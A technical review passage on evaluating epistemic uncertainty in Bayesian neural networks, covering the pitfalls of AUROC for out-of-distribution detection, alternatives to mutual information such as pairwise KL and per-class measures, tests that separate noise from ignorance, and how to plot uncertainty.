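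Results for error detection can also change sharply between datasets. In *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether uncertainty scores separate a language model's right answers from its wrong ones. With Qwen-3-4B, entropy had an AUROC of 0.74 on general-knowledge questions but 0.34 on questions about obscure people and things, where wrong answers tended to have lower entropy than right ones. They also point out that a model with zero calibration error can have an AUROC of 0.5.

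Researchers most often judge epistemic uncertainty by how well it performs in OOD detection. *probly* (2026), which compares many uncertainty methods on ImageNet, calls an input from a distribution the model was not trained on "the prototypical case of ignorance". The rest of this section is about OOD detection.

### A perfect score with negligible values

Suppose MI is between 0.001 and 0.003 bits for every familiar input and between 0.004 and 0.006 bits for every unfamiliar one. Every unfamiliar input then ranks above every familiar one, so the AUROC is 1.0. But with ten classes MI can reach 3.32 bits, so even the largest of these values is less than 0.2% of the maximum.

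When predicting a coin toss, an MI of 0.005 bits corresponds to having seen about 144 earlier tosses. An MI this low on inputs unlike anything in the training data means that the network's predictions are made as if they were based on a good deal of relevant evidence.

Dividing every uncertainty value by 1,000 leaves AUROC at 1.0, because the order stays the same. So does any other change that preserves the order, such as taking logarithms. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) says epistemic uncertainty should be close to zero inside the training set and high outside it. AUROC shows only whether the values outside are higher than those inside, so they could still be close to zero.

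### A high score with complete failure in the gap

AUROC also depends on which unfamiliar inputs the tester chooses. Suppose 90% of them lie beyond the training data and have a higher MI than every familiar input. The other 10% lie in a gap between clusters of training data and have a lower MI than every familiar input. AUROC is then 0.90, which many readers would take as a good result, but any threshold low enough to flag a single input in the gap also flags every familiar input.

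The overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for the separate regions, weighted by their shares of the unfamiliar inputs:

AUROC = Σᵣ wᵣ · AUROCᵣ

In the example, the AUROC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90. The same network would score 0.99 if 1% of the unfamiliar inputs lay in the gap, 1.0 if none did and 0.5 if half did. MFVI can produce a similar pattern in regression, because the function variance can grow beyond the data while staying low between clusters.

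Image benchmarks usually take their unfamiliar inputs from another dataset, such as house numbers for a network trained on photographs of animals and vehicles. Nobody chooses these images for their position relative to the training data, so a high AUROC gives little information about performance on inputs that fall in gaps in the training data.

The labels "familiar" and "unfamiliar" can also be wrong. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose supposedly unfamiliar images included a class the network had been trained on. AUROC was 0.326 with this mistake and 0.911 after it was corrected.

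### Evidence that mutual information ranks well

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier provide some of the best evidence for MI. They compared it with two other measures of epistemic uncertainty, which replace log-loss in the decomposition with Brier loss and zero-one loss. The Brier measure is the average squared distance of the sampled predictions from their mean. The zero-one measure is the expected gain in accuracy from knowing the true probabilities, so it is zero whenever all the samples favour the same class.

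ResNet18 networks were trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on three other datasets: CIFAR-100 (other kinds of objects), Places365 (scenes) and SVHN (house numbers). Each result is an average over three runs.

| Unfamiliar images | Method | MI | Brier | Zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Dropout | 0.829 | 0.822 | 0.702 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ensemble of five | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| CIFAR-100 | Laplace | 0.845 | 0.836 | 0.808 |
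| Places365 | Dropout | 0.837 | 0.828 | 0.714 |
| Places365 | Ensemble of five | 0.856 | 0.846 | 0.758 |
| Places365 | Laplace | 0.863 | 0.850 | 0.825 |
| SVHN | Dropout | 0.835 | 0.830 | 0.701 |
| SVHN | Ensemble of five | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.776 |
| SVHN | Laplace | 0.865 | 0.856 | 0.826 |

MI had the highest AUROC in all nine comparisons, but its lead over the Brier measure was only 0.004 to 0.013. For the ensemble on SVHN, the lead was smaller than the standard deviation between runs.

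Further tests used dropout and the Laplace approximation on pretrained networks. MI again had the highest AUROC of the three measures in every comparison, ranging from 0.711 to 0.994 for a network trained on ImageNet and from 0.971 to 0.999 for one trained on photographs of food. Some of its leads were much larger than in the earlier tests. For the ImageNet network with dropout, for example, MI scored 0.969 on images of house numbers, while the Brier measure scored only 0.580.

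The number of classes may explain this difference. If two samples are certain of different classes, MI is 1 bit and the Brier measure is 0.5. If each sample instead spreads its probability evenly over 100 classes, with no overlap between the two sets, MI is still 1 bit but the Brier measure falls to 0.005. Networks with many classes can easily spread their predictions like this on strange images.

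These results are consistent across several datasets and methods, and they support using MI to rank inputs by unfamiliarity. But the comparison included only epistemic measures, so it does not show that MI detects unfamiliar images better than predictive entropy. It also gives no raw MI values, so it cannot show whether they were the right size.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman et al., 2025) repeats the results but advises against treating MI as the best measure for every kind of shift, because AUROC depends on both the quality of the measure and the kind of unfamiliarity in the test. In the same experiments, MI had the best AUROC for OOD detection, but the zero-one measure was better at choosing examples for active learning.

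### How the order can be right when the values are wrong

An approximation that shrinks disagreement everywhere by the same factor does not affect AUROC. Suppose, as can happen in Young's linear model, that an ensemble has a hundredth of the exact posterior variance at every input, and that the exact function variance is 1% of the noise variance at familiar inputs and equal to it at unfamiliar ones:

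| Inputs | Exact MI (bits) | Ensemble MI (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.007 | 0.00007 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.5 | 0.007 |

AUROC is 1.0 for both the exact posterior and the ensemble, but the ensemble's MI for unfamiliar inputs is about 70 times too small. It is 0.007 bits, the value that familiar inputs should have. A user who learned from the exact posterior that this value is normal would have no reason for concern about the unfamiliar inputs.

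Real approximations rarely shrink every value by the same factor, but they only need to keep most of the values in order for AUROC to stay high. The collapse of MI in large models can also preserve this order, although Fellaji and Pennerath found cases where the collapse reversed it.

### What a scatter plot adds

Quantisation stores a network's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and computation. *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs* (Borras, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses AUROC together with a plot of the uncertainty values to study how few bits a BNN can use before its uncertainty estimates deteriorate.

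The researchers used mean-field variational inference to train a small network on ordinary MNIST digits and on Ambiguous-MNIST, whose images each resemble two digits. At test time they added Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing. One AUROC measures how well the network separates ordinary digits from ambiguous ones, as a test of aleatoric uncertainty. The other measures how well it separates both kinds of digits from clothing, as a test of epistemic uncertainty.

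The scatter plot has a point for each image, with expected entropy on the horizontal axis and MI on the vertical axis. Ideally, ordinary digits cluster at the bottom left, ambiguous digits at the bottom right, and clothing at the top left.

The table shows results for two kinds of quantisation. One applies only to the means and standard deviations of the weights, and the other also applies to the weights sampled from them.

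| What is quantised | Bits | Accuracy on digits | AUROC, ambiguous digits | AUROC, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32 | 97.6% | 0.970 | 0.847 |
| Means and standard deviations | 4 | 97.4% | 0.965 | 0.846 |
| Means and standard deviations | 3 | 96.5% | 0.941 | 0.931 |
| Also the sampled weights | 4 | 97.3% | 0.962 | 0.864 |
| Also the sampled weights | 3 | 96.8% | 0.949 | 0.747 |

Quantising everything to 3 bits lowered the AUROC for ambiguous digits only from 0.962 to 0.949, but the clothing and the ambiguous digits now overlapped in the plot. Both groups still had high uncertainty, but the network no longer separated the two kinds of uncertainty. The AUROC for ambiguous digits does not measure this overlap because that test includes no clothing. The AUROC for clothing did fall, from 0.864 to 0.747, but we cannot tell from that number alone whether MI fell for the clothing or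 rose for the digits.

When Borras and colleagues quantised only the means and standard deviations, the AUROC for clothing rose from 0.846 with 4 bits to 0.931 with 3. They report that the 3-bit network had become worse at separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, yet someone who chose a network by AUROC would pick it over the full-precision one.

In the most extreme case, full quantisation to 2 bits, accuracy fell to about 10%, no better than guessing among ten digits, and all the images lay within a narrow range of both uncertainties on the plot. The AUROC for clothing was still about 0.93. Borras and colleagues crossed this value out because the network's predictions had collapsed.

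The plot shows whether the values are large or small, but not what they would be under the exact posterior. The ideal position for clothing images on the plot is also debatable, because the definition of MI doesn't require each sampled network to be certain about an unfamiliar image. Since clothing is the only unfamiliar category, neither the plot nor the AUROC shows what happens to inputs between clusters of digits.

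### Is detecting unfamiliar inputs a fair test?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a classifier's uncertainty is the wrong tool for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Training a network to tell cats from dogs doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes both from airplanes. If an airplane happens to have a feature that separates the two animals, the network may classify it as a cat with high confidence. The network's uncertainty is about which known label fits best, not whether the input came from a different distribution.

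Li and colleagues show that a network can be uncertain about familiar images and confident about unfamiliar ones. Some ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so a network is rightly uncertain how to label them even though they are familiar. When the researchers compared only these photographs with unfamiliar ones, AUROC was around 0.6. Networks were also as confident about unfamiliar pictures of striped textures as about familiar images, and detection was close to chance.

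Most of this evidence concerns the uncertainty of single networks rather than MI. In principle, MI avoids the problem with ambiguous photographs, because posterior samples can all assign two labels equal probability, which keeps MI low. The airplane problem remains if all the samples have learned the same distinguishing feature.

Li and colleagues give a separate argument against using epistemic uncertainty to detect unfamiliar inputs. With unlimited training data, the posterior narrows to a single setting of the weights, so MI falls to zero for every input, including unfamiliar ones. Even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty could not detect them then. To illustrate, they applied a Laplace approximation to the last layer of a network that classifies airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training data grew, the posterior narrowed and detection got worse, until it was nearly as bad as with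 a single network.

The experiment plotted the highest class probability in the averaged prediction rather than MI, so it is only indirect evidence about MI. The argument also depends on the assumption that familiar data eventually determine the predictions for unfamiliar inputs. That is reasonable for a last layer with few weights, but not always true. In Young's example with a hidden bit, MI at the unseen input stays at 1 bit no matter how many examples we collect elsewhere.

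Where the assumption does hold, the argument counts more against the test than against MI. If the data have settled the model's predictions at an unfamiliar input, a low MI there is correct under the model's assumptions, but the test penalizes it. For example, a photograph of a rare dog breed may be unlike anything in the training set and still be obviously a dog. A fair test of MI needs inputs on which samples from the exact posterior would disagree, but those samples may agree on an unfamiliar input. The AUROC from this test therefore does not prove MI right or wrong.

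Researchers who cite the critique have mostly accepted it but still use the test. Hofman and colleagues cite it as a reason for caution about their own result. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, report AUROCs for a method that represents uncertainty as a set of plausible distributions. They say they do not claim to resolve the objection, but note that their method compares each input directly with the training data. *Decodable but Not Detectable* treats its finding about mislabelled benchmarks as complementary to the critique. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) still takes good OOD detection as a sign of good epistemic uncertainty.

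The test is still useful to someone who wants to detect a particular kind of unusual input, such as images from a faulty scanner. It measures how well MI detects those inputs, whether or not MI is a correct measure of epistemic uncertainty.

### What to report beside AUROC

The separate AUROCs are 1.0 and 0, so reporting results for each region or type of unfamiliar input would have exposed the failure in the gap. *probly* partly does this by reporting one average for unfamiliar images that resemble the training data and another for those that are very different. For data with few input variables, evaluators can also separate inputs in gaps from inputs beyond the data. The lowest result is more informative than the average if an error in any region would be serious.

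An evaluation should also show the raw MI values in bits, on a common scale for familiar and unfamiliar inputs. A histogram is enough. In the example with a perfect AUROC, it would show that no value exceeded 0.006 bits. Rescaling each set to run from 0 to 1 would hide this.

Users also need to know how often an uncertainty score misses unfamiliar inputs at a threshold they could set. A common choice is the threshold that 95% of familiar inputs score below, because users can find it without unfamiliar data. Li and colleagues report that at this threshold, uncertainty scores from 14 single networks missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average.

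A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many unfamiliar inputs. If the scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs are Gaussian with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.872, the highest in the CIFAR-10 experiments, corresponds to missing about 52% of unfamiliar inputs at this threshold. The actual miss rate could be higher or lower, because ROC curves of different shapes can have the same area.

The usefulness of an alarm also depends on how rare unfamiliar inputs are, which does not affect AUROC. If 100 of 100,000 inputs are unfamiliar, the same threshold would catch about 48 of them but also flag 4,995 familiar inputs, so only about 1% of the alarms would be genuine. For such cases, *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) recommends the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects the share of alarms that are genuine. That share depends on the mix of inputs, so the test set should contain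 about the same proportion of unfamiliar inputs as the system will meet in use.

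## Do other measures of epistemic uncertainty work better?

Some replacements for mutual information (MI) work better for particular tasks, but they all summarize the same posterior samples. They can weight disagreements between samples differently, but they cannot detect disagreements that the samples do not contain. In experiments, how researchers obtained the samples has mattered at least as much as which measure they used.

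### Comparing the samples with one another

MI measures how far the individual predictions lie from their average. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023) object in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* that this treats the average as if it were the truth. If models with half the posterior probability predict that a coin always lands heads, and the rest predict that it always lands tails, the average probability of heads is 0.5, which no plausible model predicts.

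They therefore compare the samples directly. One draws two settings of the weights, θ and θ′, independently from the posterior and averages the KL divergence between their predictions:

expected pairwise KL = E[ KL( p(y | θ) ‖ p(y | θ′) ) ]

The logarithm of p(y | θ) / p(y | θ′) equals the logarithm of p(y | θ) / p̄(y) plus that of p̄(y) / p(y | θ′). Averaging the two parts separately gives

expected pairwise KL = MI + E[ KL( p̄ ‖ p(y | θ′) ) ]

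The last term is the reverse mutual information, which swaps the two distributions in the formula for MI. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024) says that Malinin and Gales introduced it for models that generate sequences, where it is easier than MI to estimate from samples.

Suppose the true model is a random draw from the posterior and predictions are scored by log-loss. MI is then the expected extra loss from predicting with the average of the networks instead of the true model. Pairwise KL is the expected extra loss from predicting with a single randomly drawn network, and reverse MI is how much averaging reduces that loss. A BNN normally predicts with the average, so MI is the right measure of its expected extra loss.

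Pairwise KL has no upper limit. It is infinite for the coin that always lands on one unknown side and 0.72 bits for a uniform belief about the bias. It therefore departs further than mutual information from the axiom that a uniform belief should have the highest epistemic uncertainty. Schweighofer and colleagues accept this because they care about how much the plausible predictions differ rather than how many models remain possible.

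Pairwise KL has no upper limit, which helps when a classifier's outputs saturate. With two classes, pairwise KL in nats equals the covariance between the sampled probabilities and their logits, so it keeps growing with the logits. In the earlier example, where 98% of the samples favour the same class far from the data, MI rises only from 0.13 to 0.14 bits between x = 10 and x = 100, while pairwise KL rises from 0.74 to 7.0 bits. But if all the samples favour the same class, with logits of 10, 40 and 90, pairwise KL is only 0.0008 bits.

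The same property makes pairwise KL unstable. Suppose one of two samples gives a class a probability of 0.01 and the other gives it 10⁻¹⁰. That class adds 0.066 bits to pairwise KL. If the smaller probability is 10⁻²⁰, it adds 0.149 bits, although the difference between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻²⁰ has no practical meaning. It adds 0.005 bits to MI in both cases.

Gillis and Trappenberg describe a bounded alternative that compares each pair of samples by Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average KL divergence of the two predictions from their midpoint. They suggest that comparing pairs avoids a weakness of MI, which can be low when the samples make spread-out but different predictions. With two samples, however, the midpoint is the average prediction, so this measure is half of MI and ranks inputs the same way. With M samples and C classes, both pairwise measures need about M²C operations, compared with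 MC for MI.

### Variance and label-wise measures

Variance avoids logarithms altogether. Let pₖ be the probability that a sampled network gives to class k, and μₖ its average over the posterior. Whether the outcome belongs to class k is a yes-or-no question, and its variance splits into two parts:

μₖ(1 − μₖ) = E[ pₖ(1 − pₖ) ] + Var(pₖ)

The left side is the total uncertainty about the class. The expected variance on the right is the aleatoric part, and the variance of the predicted probabilities is the epistemic part.

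*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman et al., 2024) applies such measures to each label separately and sums the results to get an overall value. It also allows entropy-based measures for each label. The separate values are useful when some mistakes are more serious than others, for example when one subtype of a disease requires expensive treatment.

Variance satisfies the axiom that shifting a belief without changing its shape should not change epistemic uncertainty. But it does not make the uniform belief on [0, 1] the most uncertain. That belief has a variance of 0.083, while a belief split evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 0.25. Variance also has the weakness with rare classes that Toure and Stephens criticize, since a class with a low average probability cannot have a high variance.

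### Dividing mutual information among the classes

To correct for this, Toure and Stephens divide the variance of each class by twice its average probability:

Cₖ = Var(pₖ) / (2μₖ)

The formula comes from approximating entropy by a quadratic function around the average prediction. The second derivative of −p ln p is −1/p, so disagreement about an unlikely class counts for more. The approximation has no terms that link different classes, so it splits into one contribution per class, and these add up to approximately MI in nats.

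The approximation can fail for the rare classes it is meant to help with. Suppose one sampled network in 100 is certain of a class and the other 99 rule it out. The average probability is 0.01 and the variance is 0.0099, so Cₖ is 0.495 nats. The class's exact contribution to MI, E[pₖ ln(pₖ/μₖ)], is 0.046 nats.

Toure and Stephens prefer Cₖ because the exact contribution shrinks for rare classes. They treat Cₖ as unreliable when the ratio of the next term's size in the approximation to Cₖ exceeds 0.3. In this example the ratio is about 33. Cₖ can still draw attention to a rare class in such a case, but one should not read it as that class's share of MI.

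### The same predictions under each measure

The table applies the measures to two samples and two classes. The columns are in bits except for variance, which is for one class.

| Predictions of the two samples | MI | Reverse MI | Pairwise KL | Variance | Sum of Cₖ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.531 | 0.737 | 1.268 | 0.160 | 0.462 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.919 | 2.329 | 3.248 | 0.240 | 0.693 |
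| 0.95 and 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the two samples' predictions move from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.99 and 0.01, variance rises by 50%, MI by 73%, and pairwise KL by 156%. Pairwise KL rises most because each sample gives almost no probability to the outcome that is likely under the other.

When both samples predict 0.95, every measure is zero because each depends on differences between the samples. Like MI, the other measures can't show that the shared prediction is wrong or that samples from the exact posterior would have disagreed.

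The measures also shrink together when an approximation removes only part of the disagreement. Suppose the exact posterior gives predictions of 0.6 and 0.4, but the approximation gives 0.51 and 0.49. Each measure falls by about 99%: MI from 0.029 to 0.0003 bits, pairwise KL from 0.058 to 0.0006 bits, and variance from 0.01 to 0.0001.

Restoring the disagreement requires different samples. Schweighofer and colleagues mention an earlier method of theirs that searches for models contributing a lot to the estimate of epistemic uncertainty, instead of drawing them from the posterior at random.

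### How much does the choice change the ranking?

Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*, compared a deep ensemble of ten networks, Monte Carlo dropout and a BNN trained with MFVI. The networks predicted which proteins bind to a stretch of DNA or RNA, or identified a cell's type from its gene activity. Saran and colleagues mainly measured uncertainty by the standard deviation of the predicted probability, but also computed MI from the same samples.

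They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of input pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones.

| Task | BNN | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell type | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Proteins that bind RNA | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Proteins that bind DNA (simulated) | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

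For the BNN and the ensemble, tau was between 0.86 and 0.98. If there are no ties, the two measures put 93% to 99% of pairs in the same order. Such close agreement is unsurprising when the individual predictions differ little, because MI is then roughly proportional to the variance divided by a factor that depends on the average prediction.

Changing the method that produced the samples had a much larger effect than changing the measure. When Saran and colleagues compared methods using the standard deviation, the median tau was between 0.51 and 0.78 on the DNA data and the RNA data with one label per sequence. On the cell data with equally common types, it was 0.12 between dropout and the BNN, and −0.12 between dropout and the ensemble.

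In another test, they added training data for two of three RNA-binding proteins and left the amount for the third almost unchanged, which made the third relatively rare. The BNN's median uncertainty on the third protein rose more than twentyfold, while the ensemble's fell to about a quarter of its earlier value. Standard deviation and MI both showed these changes.

These tasks had three to six classes. The choice of measure can matter more on ImageNet, which has 1,000. Schweighofer and colleagues tested whether uncertainty separates ordinary ImageNet photographs from ImageNet-O, which contains unfamiliar objects, and ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that tend to fool classifiers. The table gives the AUROCs.

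| Images | Source of the samples | MI | Pairwise KL | Predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-O | Stochastic gradient HMC, last layer | 0.675 | 0.689 | 0.609 |
| ImageNet-O | Dropout, last layer | 0.682 | 0.720 | 0.631 |
| ImageNet-O | Ensemble of ten last layers | 0.561 | 0.605 | 0.600 |
| ImageNet-O | Ensemble of ten whole networks | 0.717 | 0.718 | 0.703 |
| ImageNet-A | Stochastic gradient HMC, last layer | 0.785 | 0.792 | 0.677 |
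| ImageNet-A | Dropout, last layer | 0.829 | 0.860 | 0.795 |
| ImageNet-A | Ensemble of ten last layers | 0.694 | 0.813 | 0.819 |
| ImageNet-A | Ensemble of ten whole networks | 0.890 | 0.880 | 0.887 |

Pairwise KL beat MI in seven of the eight comparisons. Its largest gain was for networks that shared everything except their last layer, where it scored 0.813 and MI scored 0.694. Predictive entropy scored slightly higher than pairwise KL there. With ten whole networks, pairwise KL's advantage disappeared on ImageNet-O, and MI did better on ImageNet-A.

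Schweighofer and colleagues found in their 2024 follow-up that no measure was best everywhere. In one test, an ensemble of ten networks classified only the images it was least uncertain about, with the share of images kept ranging from 50% to 100%. Averaged over these shares and four datasets, accuracy was 90.1% when images were selected by MI, 89.8% by pairwise KL and 89.5% by reverse MI. Selecting by predictive entropy gave 90.2%, and selecting at random gave 83.0%.

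They concluded that a good selection rule for active learning must capture MI faithfully, because the goal is to gain information about the weights. A measure that detects unusual images better than MI is therefore not necessarily better for active learning, MI's original use.

### Choosing which eye scans to refer

Per-class measures have a clearer advantage when some mistakes are much worse than others. Toure and Stephens tested this on diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. They pooled 39,970 photographs of the retina and sorted them into four grades, the two most severe of which require treatment. They used a BNN to grade the images and a rule based on uncertainty to choose which ones to refer to a doctor.

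The score was the share of unreferred severe cases that the network called safe, summarized as the area under its curve across all possible referral rates. Lower is better. Selecting cases by MI gave an area of 0.436, while selecting by the larger Cₖ of the two severe grades gave 0.285, a reduction of 34.7%. The summed variance of the severe grades gave 0.650, the worst result of the ten rules. One of these grades had an average probability of only about 0.06, so its variance was necessarily small.

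MI does not take into account which grades are dangerous, and part of the gain comes from including this information in the rule. But the information was not enough by itself, since a rule that calculated MI separately for each severe grade, as a yes-or-no question, scored 0.452. The sum of all the Cₖ ranked images almost the same way as MI, with a rank correlation of 0.998 on 7,948 test images. The benefit therefore came from using the contributions of the severe grades separately.

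Many serious errors remained despite the improvement. When the network kept 80% of the images, it classified 30.2% of the severe cases among them as safe, compared with 33.9% when it selected images by MI.

Toure and Stephens then repeated the test with dropout. They also used a rule for detecting confusion between safe and severe grades. It gives a high score when both grades have a high Cₖ and probability shifts from one to the other across samples.

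| Source of the samples | MI | Larger Cₖ of the severe grades | Confusion between safe and severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational BNN | 0.436 | 0.285 | 0.416 |
| Dropout | 0.425 | 0.419 | 0.197 |

With dropout, the rule based on the larger Cₖ was barely better than MI, while the confusion rule, which had previously had only a small advantage, gave the best result of all. The confusion rule also gave the best result with an ensemble of five networks, at 0.223. Toure and Stephens conclude that the quality of the approximate posterior affects the results at least as much as the choice of measure. A hospital would have to test the combination of rule and posterior it planned to use, because the best rule for one kind of posterior may offer almost no improvement with another.

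### Can the estimates separate noise from ignorance?

A measure of epistemic uncertainty should also respond to missing knowledge and not to noise. In 2024, Mucsányi and colleagues tested whether nineteen methods separate the two on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. According to Toure and Stephens's summary, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates often ranked inputs in a similar order, which might mean that both measure the same thing.

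But correct estimates can be correlated too. Suppose a network has learned from 1,000 sharp images with 1% label noise and 50 blurred ones with 30%. If we treat the labels in each group as flips of a biased coin, the sharp images have an aleatoric uncertainty of 0.08 bits and an MI of about 0.0007 bits, while the blurred ones have 0.88 and about 0.014 bits. Both estimates should be higher for the blurred images, because their labels are noisier and the network has seen fewer of them.

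Some measures correlate with noise even when the amount of data is equal. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the variance of the belief about a coin's bias is 0.0024, but after 90 heads it is 0.0009. MI is the same in both cases. Measured by variance, epistemic uncertainty is therefore higher for the noisier coin, even though there is no error in the inference.

The general argument comes from De Jong and colleagues (2026), who, according to Toure and Stephens, prove that valid estimates must be correlated, so low correlation is the wrong goal. They propose orthogonality as the criterion instead and find that no current method fully achieves it. The coin example shows that the correlation need not appear in every set of inputs, but the argument is convincing where noise and difficulty occur together, as they do in many real datasets.

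A better test changes one kind of uncertainty at a time and checks whether the estimate of the other stays the same. De Jong and colleagues used this test and found that pretrained deep ensembles separated the two kinds less well than networks trained from scratch.

Toure and Stephens reached the same conclusion by adding only label noise. They replaced 10% to 50% of the training labels at random and measured the percentage change in the epistemic estimate for each 1% change in the aleatoric estimate. Zero means the epistemic estimate did not change with the noise, and they treat values above 0.3 as substantial contamination. The table gives the range of absolute values over five noise levels.

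| Network | MI | Sum of Cₖ |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing images, fully Bayesian network | 0.005–0.023 | 0.002–0.005 |
| CIFAR-10, fully Bayesian network | 0.009–0.040 | 0.004–0.047 |
| CIFAR-10, fixed pretrained network with a Bayesian final part | 0.737–1.830 | 0.760–1.970 |

Changing the measure made little practical difference in any row. On CIFAR-10, using a fixed pretrained network raised the ratio for MI at least eighteenfold at every noise level. This is a problem for methods that add Bayesian inference only to the end of an existing network, which are popular because they need little compute.

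Label noise also raised MI in the genomics study. Saran and colleagues swapped half the training labels between two of the six DNA-binding proteins. The BNN's median MI then rose about 16-fold when it predicted one of these proteins and 49-fold when it predicted the other. They note that with a well-specified posterior, this noise would show up in the average prediction rather than in disagreement between the sampled networks, and suggest that the networks had fitted the wrong labels in different ways.

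A ratio near zero in the noise test does not prove that the epistemic estimate is right. If a network's MI stayed at 0.0001 bits however the labels changed, the ratio would be exactly zero, even if the correct value were 0.5 bits. The test also needs to increase epistemic uncertainty, for example by removing training examples from one region, to check that MI rises when it should.

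## What does looking at the predictions show that the scores do not?

A plot of the predictions shows where in the input space the sampled networks disagree and by how much, including in regions without labelled test points, which most scores do not cover. But a plot alone does not show how large mutual information (MI) should be, which requires a reference such as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC).

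In *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) compared mean-field variational inference (MFVI) with HMC on the two-moons task, in which two classes of points form interlocking half-circles. They removed the points in a central square from the training data. Both methods had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.032. Their Brier scores, which measure the squared distance between predicted probabilities and outcomes, were 0.049 for MFVI and 0.047 for HMC.

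In the heat maps, HMC distinguished uncertainty caused by overlapping classes from uncertainty caused by missing data. With MFVI, expected entropy was high in the missing square as well as in the overlap, so the decomposition counted uncertainty from missing data as noise. ECE and the Brier score depend only on the averaged prediction, so neither could have revealed this.

### How to plot uncertainty

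For regression with one input, one plots the average prediction as a curve with a band around it, often two standard deviations on each side. It helps to draw separate bands for the function value and for the outcome, which includes noise. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (Klein, 2025) uses three panels. The top one shows the data and total uncertainty, the middle one compares predicted and true noise, and the bottom one shows epistemic uncertainty beside a curve of how sparse the training data are.

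When inputs are two-dimensional, one can compute MI and expected entropy at every point of a grid and plot each as a heat map. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (2026) does this for the two moons dataset, on a 100 by 100 grid that extends beyond the data. It maps total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately, with 30 and with 100 training points, so readers can also see how the epistemic map changes as data are added.

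With more inputs, one can plot a slice along the line between two clusters. If their centres are a and b, the points on the line are

x(t) = a + t(b − a)

The cluster centres are at t = 0 and t = 1, the gap is between them, and values below 0 or above 1 are beyond the clusters. Foong and colleagues show a slice like this under each of their heat maps. The line may pass close to other training data, so plotting the distance to the nearest training example is also useful.

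### What a sound plot looks like

On a regression task with a gap between clusters of training data, the uncertainty band for the function should be narrow at each cluster and widen towards the middle of the gap. Individual posterior samples should run close together through the data, spread out in the gap and converge again on the other side. When the network underestimates its uncertainty, the samples stay close together across the gap and the band hardly widens.

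On the two moons dataset, expected entropy should be high mainly where the classes overlap. MI should be low along both moons and rise away from them, because the sampled networks extend the boundary between the classes in different directions. A plot is suspicious if MI forms a thin ridge along the boundary and is close to zero everywhere else, even in the corners. The approximation may not be at fault, though, since samples from the exact posterior can also agree far from the data.

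Klein found that much of the ambiguity where the classes overlap shows up as MI in networks sampled with HMC, and regards this as a misattribution. Some MI is correct there, though, because a finite dataset leaves the exact position of the boundary uncertain.

### Good scores beside a poor plot

Klein trained networks with each of 27 activation functions, the functions that hidden units apply to their inputs. The regression task was a noisy sine wave with several gaps in the training data. All the networks had two hidden layers of 50 units and used HMC.

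One of the scores was the correlation between epistemic uncertainty and the sparsity of the training data. The table shows this correlation for four of the networks, along with their results on two moons. AUROC measures how well epistemic uncertainty separates inputs in regions without data from other inputs.

| Activation function | Squared error, sine | Correlation with sparsity, sine | AUROC, sine | Accuracy, two moons | AUROC, two moons |
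|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanhshrink | 0.0032 | 0.97 | 0.914 | 89.9% | 0.761 |
| Sigmoid | 0.0018 | 0.47 | 0.982 | 90.5% | 0.476 |
| ReLU | 0.0044 | 0.35 | 0.983 | 89.7% | 0.855 |
| Sine | 0.0132 | 0.72 | 0.998 | 86.1% | 0.966 |

Tanhshrink had the highest correlation of all 27 functions and a low prediction error, but Klein judged that its plot showed far too little uncertainty in the gaps. Correlation can be high even when the uncertainty values are too small because, like AUROC, it does not depend on their overall size. The sigmoid network had half the correlation but a more realistic plot. Tanhshrink's AUROC of 0.914 was some warning, since it was the lowest of any network that fitted the curve well, but many readers would accept that value.

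The narrow band came from HMC, so an approximation such as MFVI was not at fault. If HMC converged, the band is the exact posterior for a Tanhshrink network with that prior, and Klein's objection is to the model.

### Choices that make an inspection informative

Of the ten networks that Klein compared on the two moons dataset, the sigmoid network had the highest accuracy, but it remained confident far outside the training data. A plot shows this only if it extends well beyond the data.

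MI or the function band needs its own panel, because noise can hide changes in epistemic uncertainty in the outcome band. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the function's standard deviation rises from 0.05 near the data to 0.1 in the gap. MI rises fourfold, from 0.007 to 0.028 bits, but the outcome band widens by only 1.5%.

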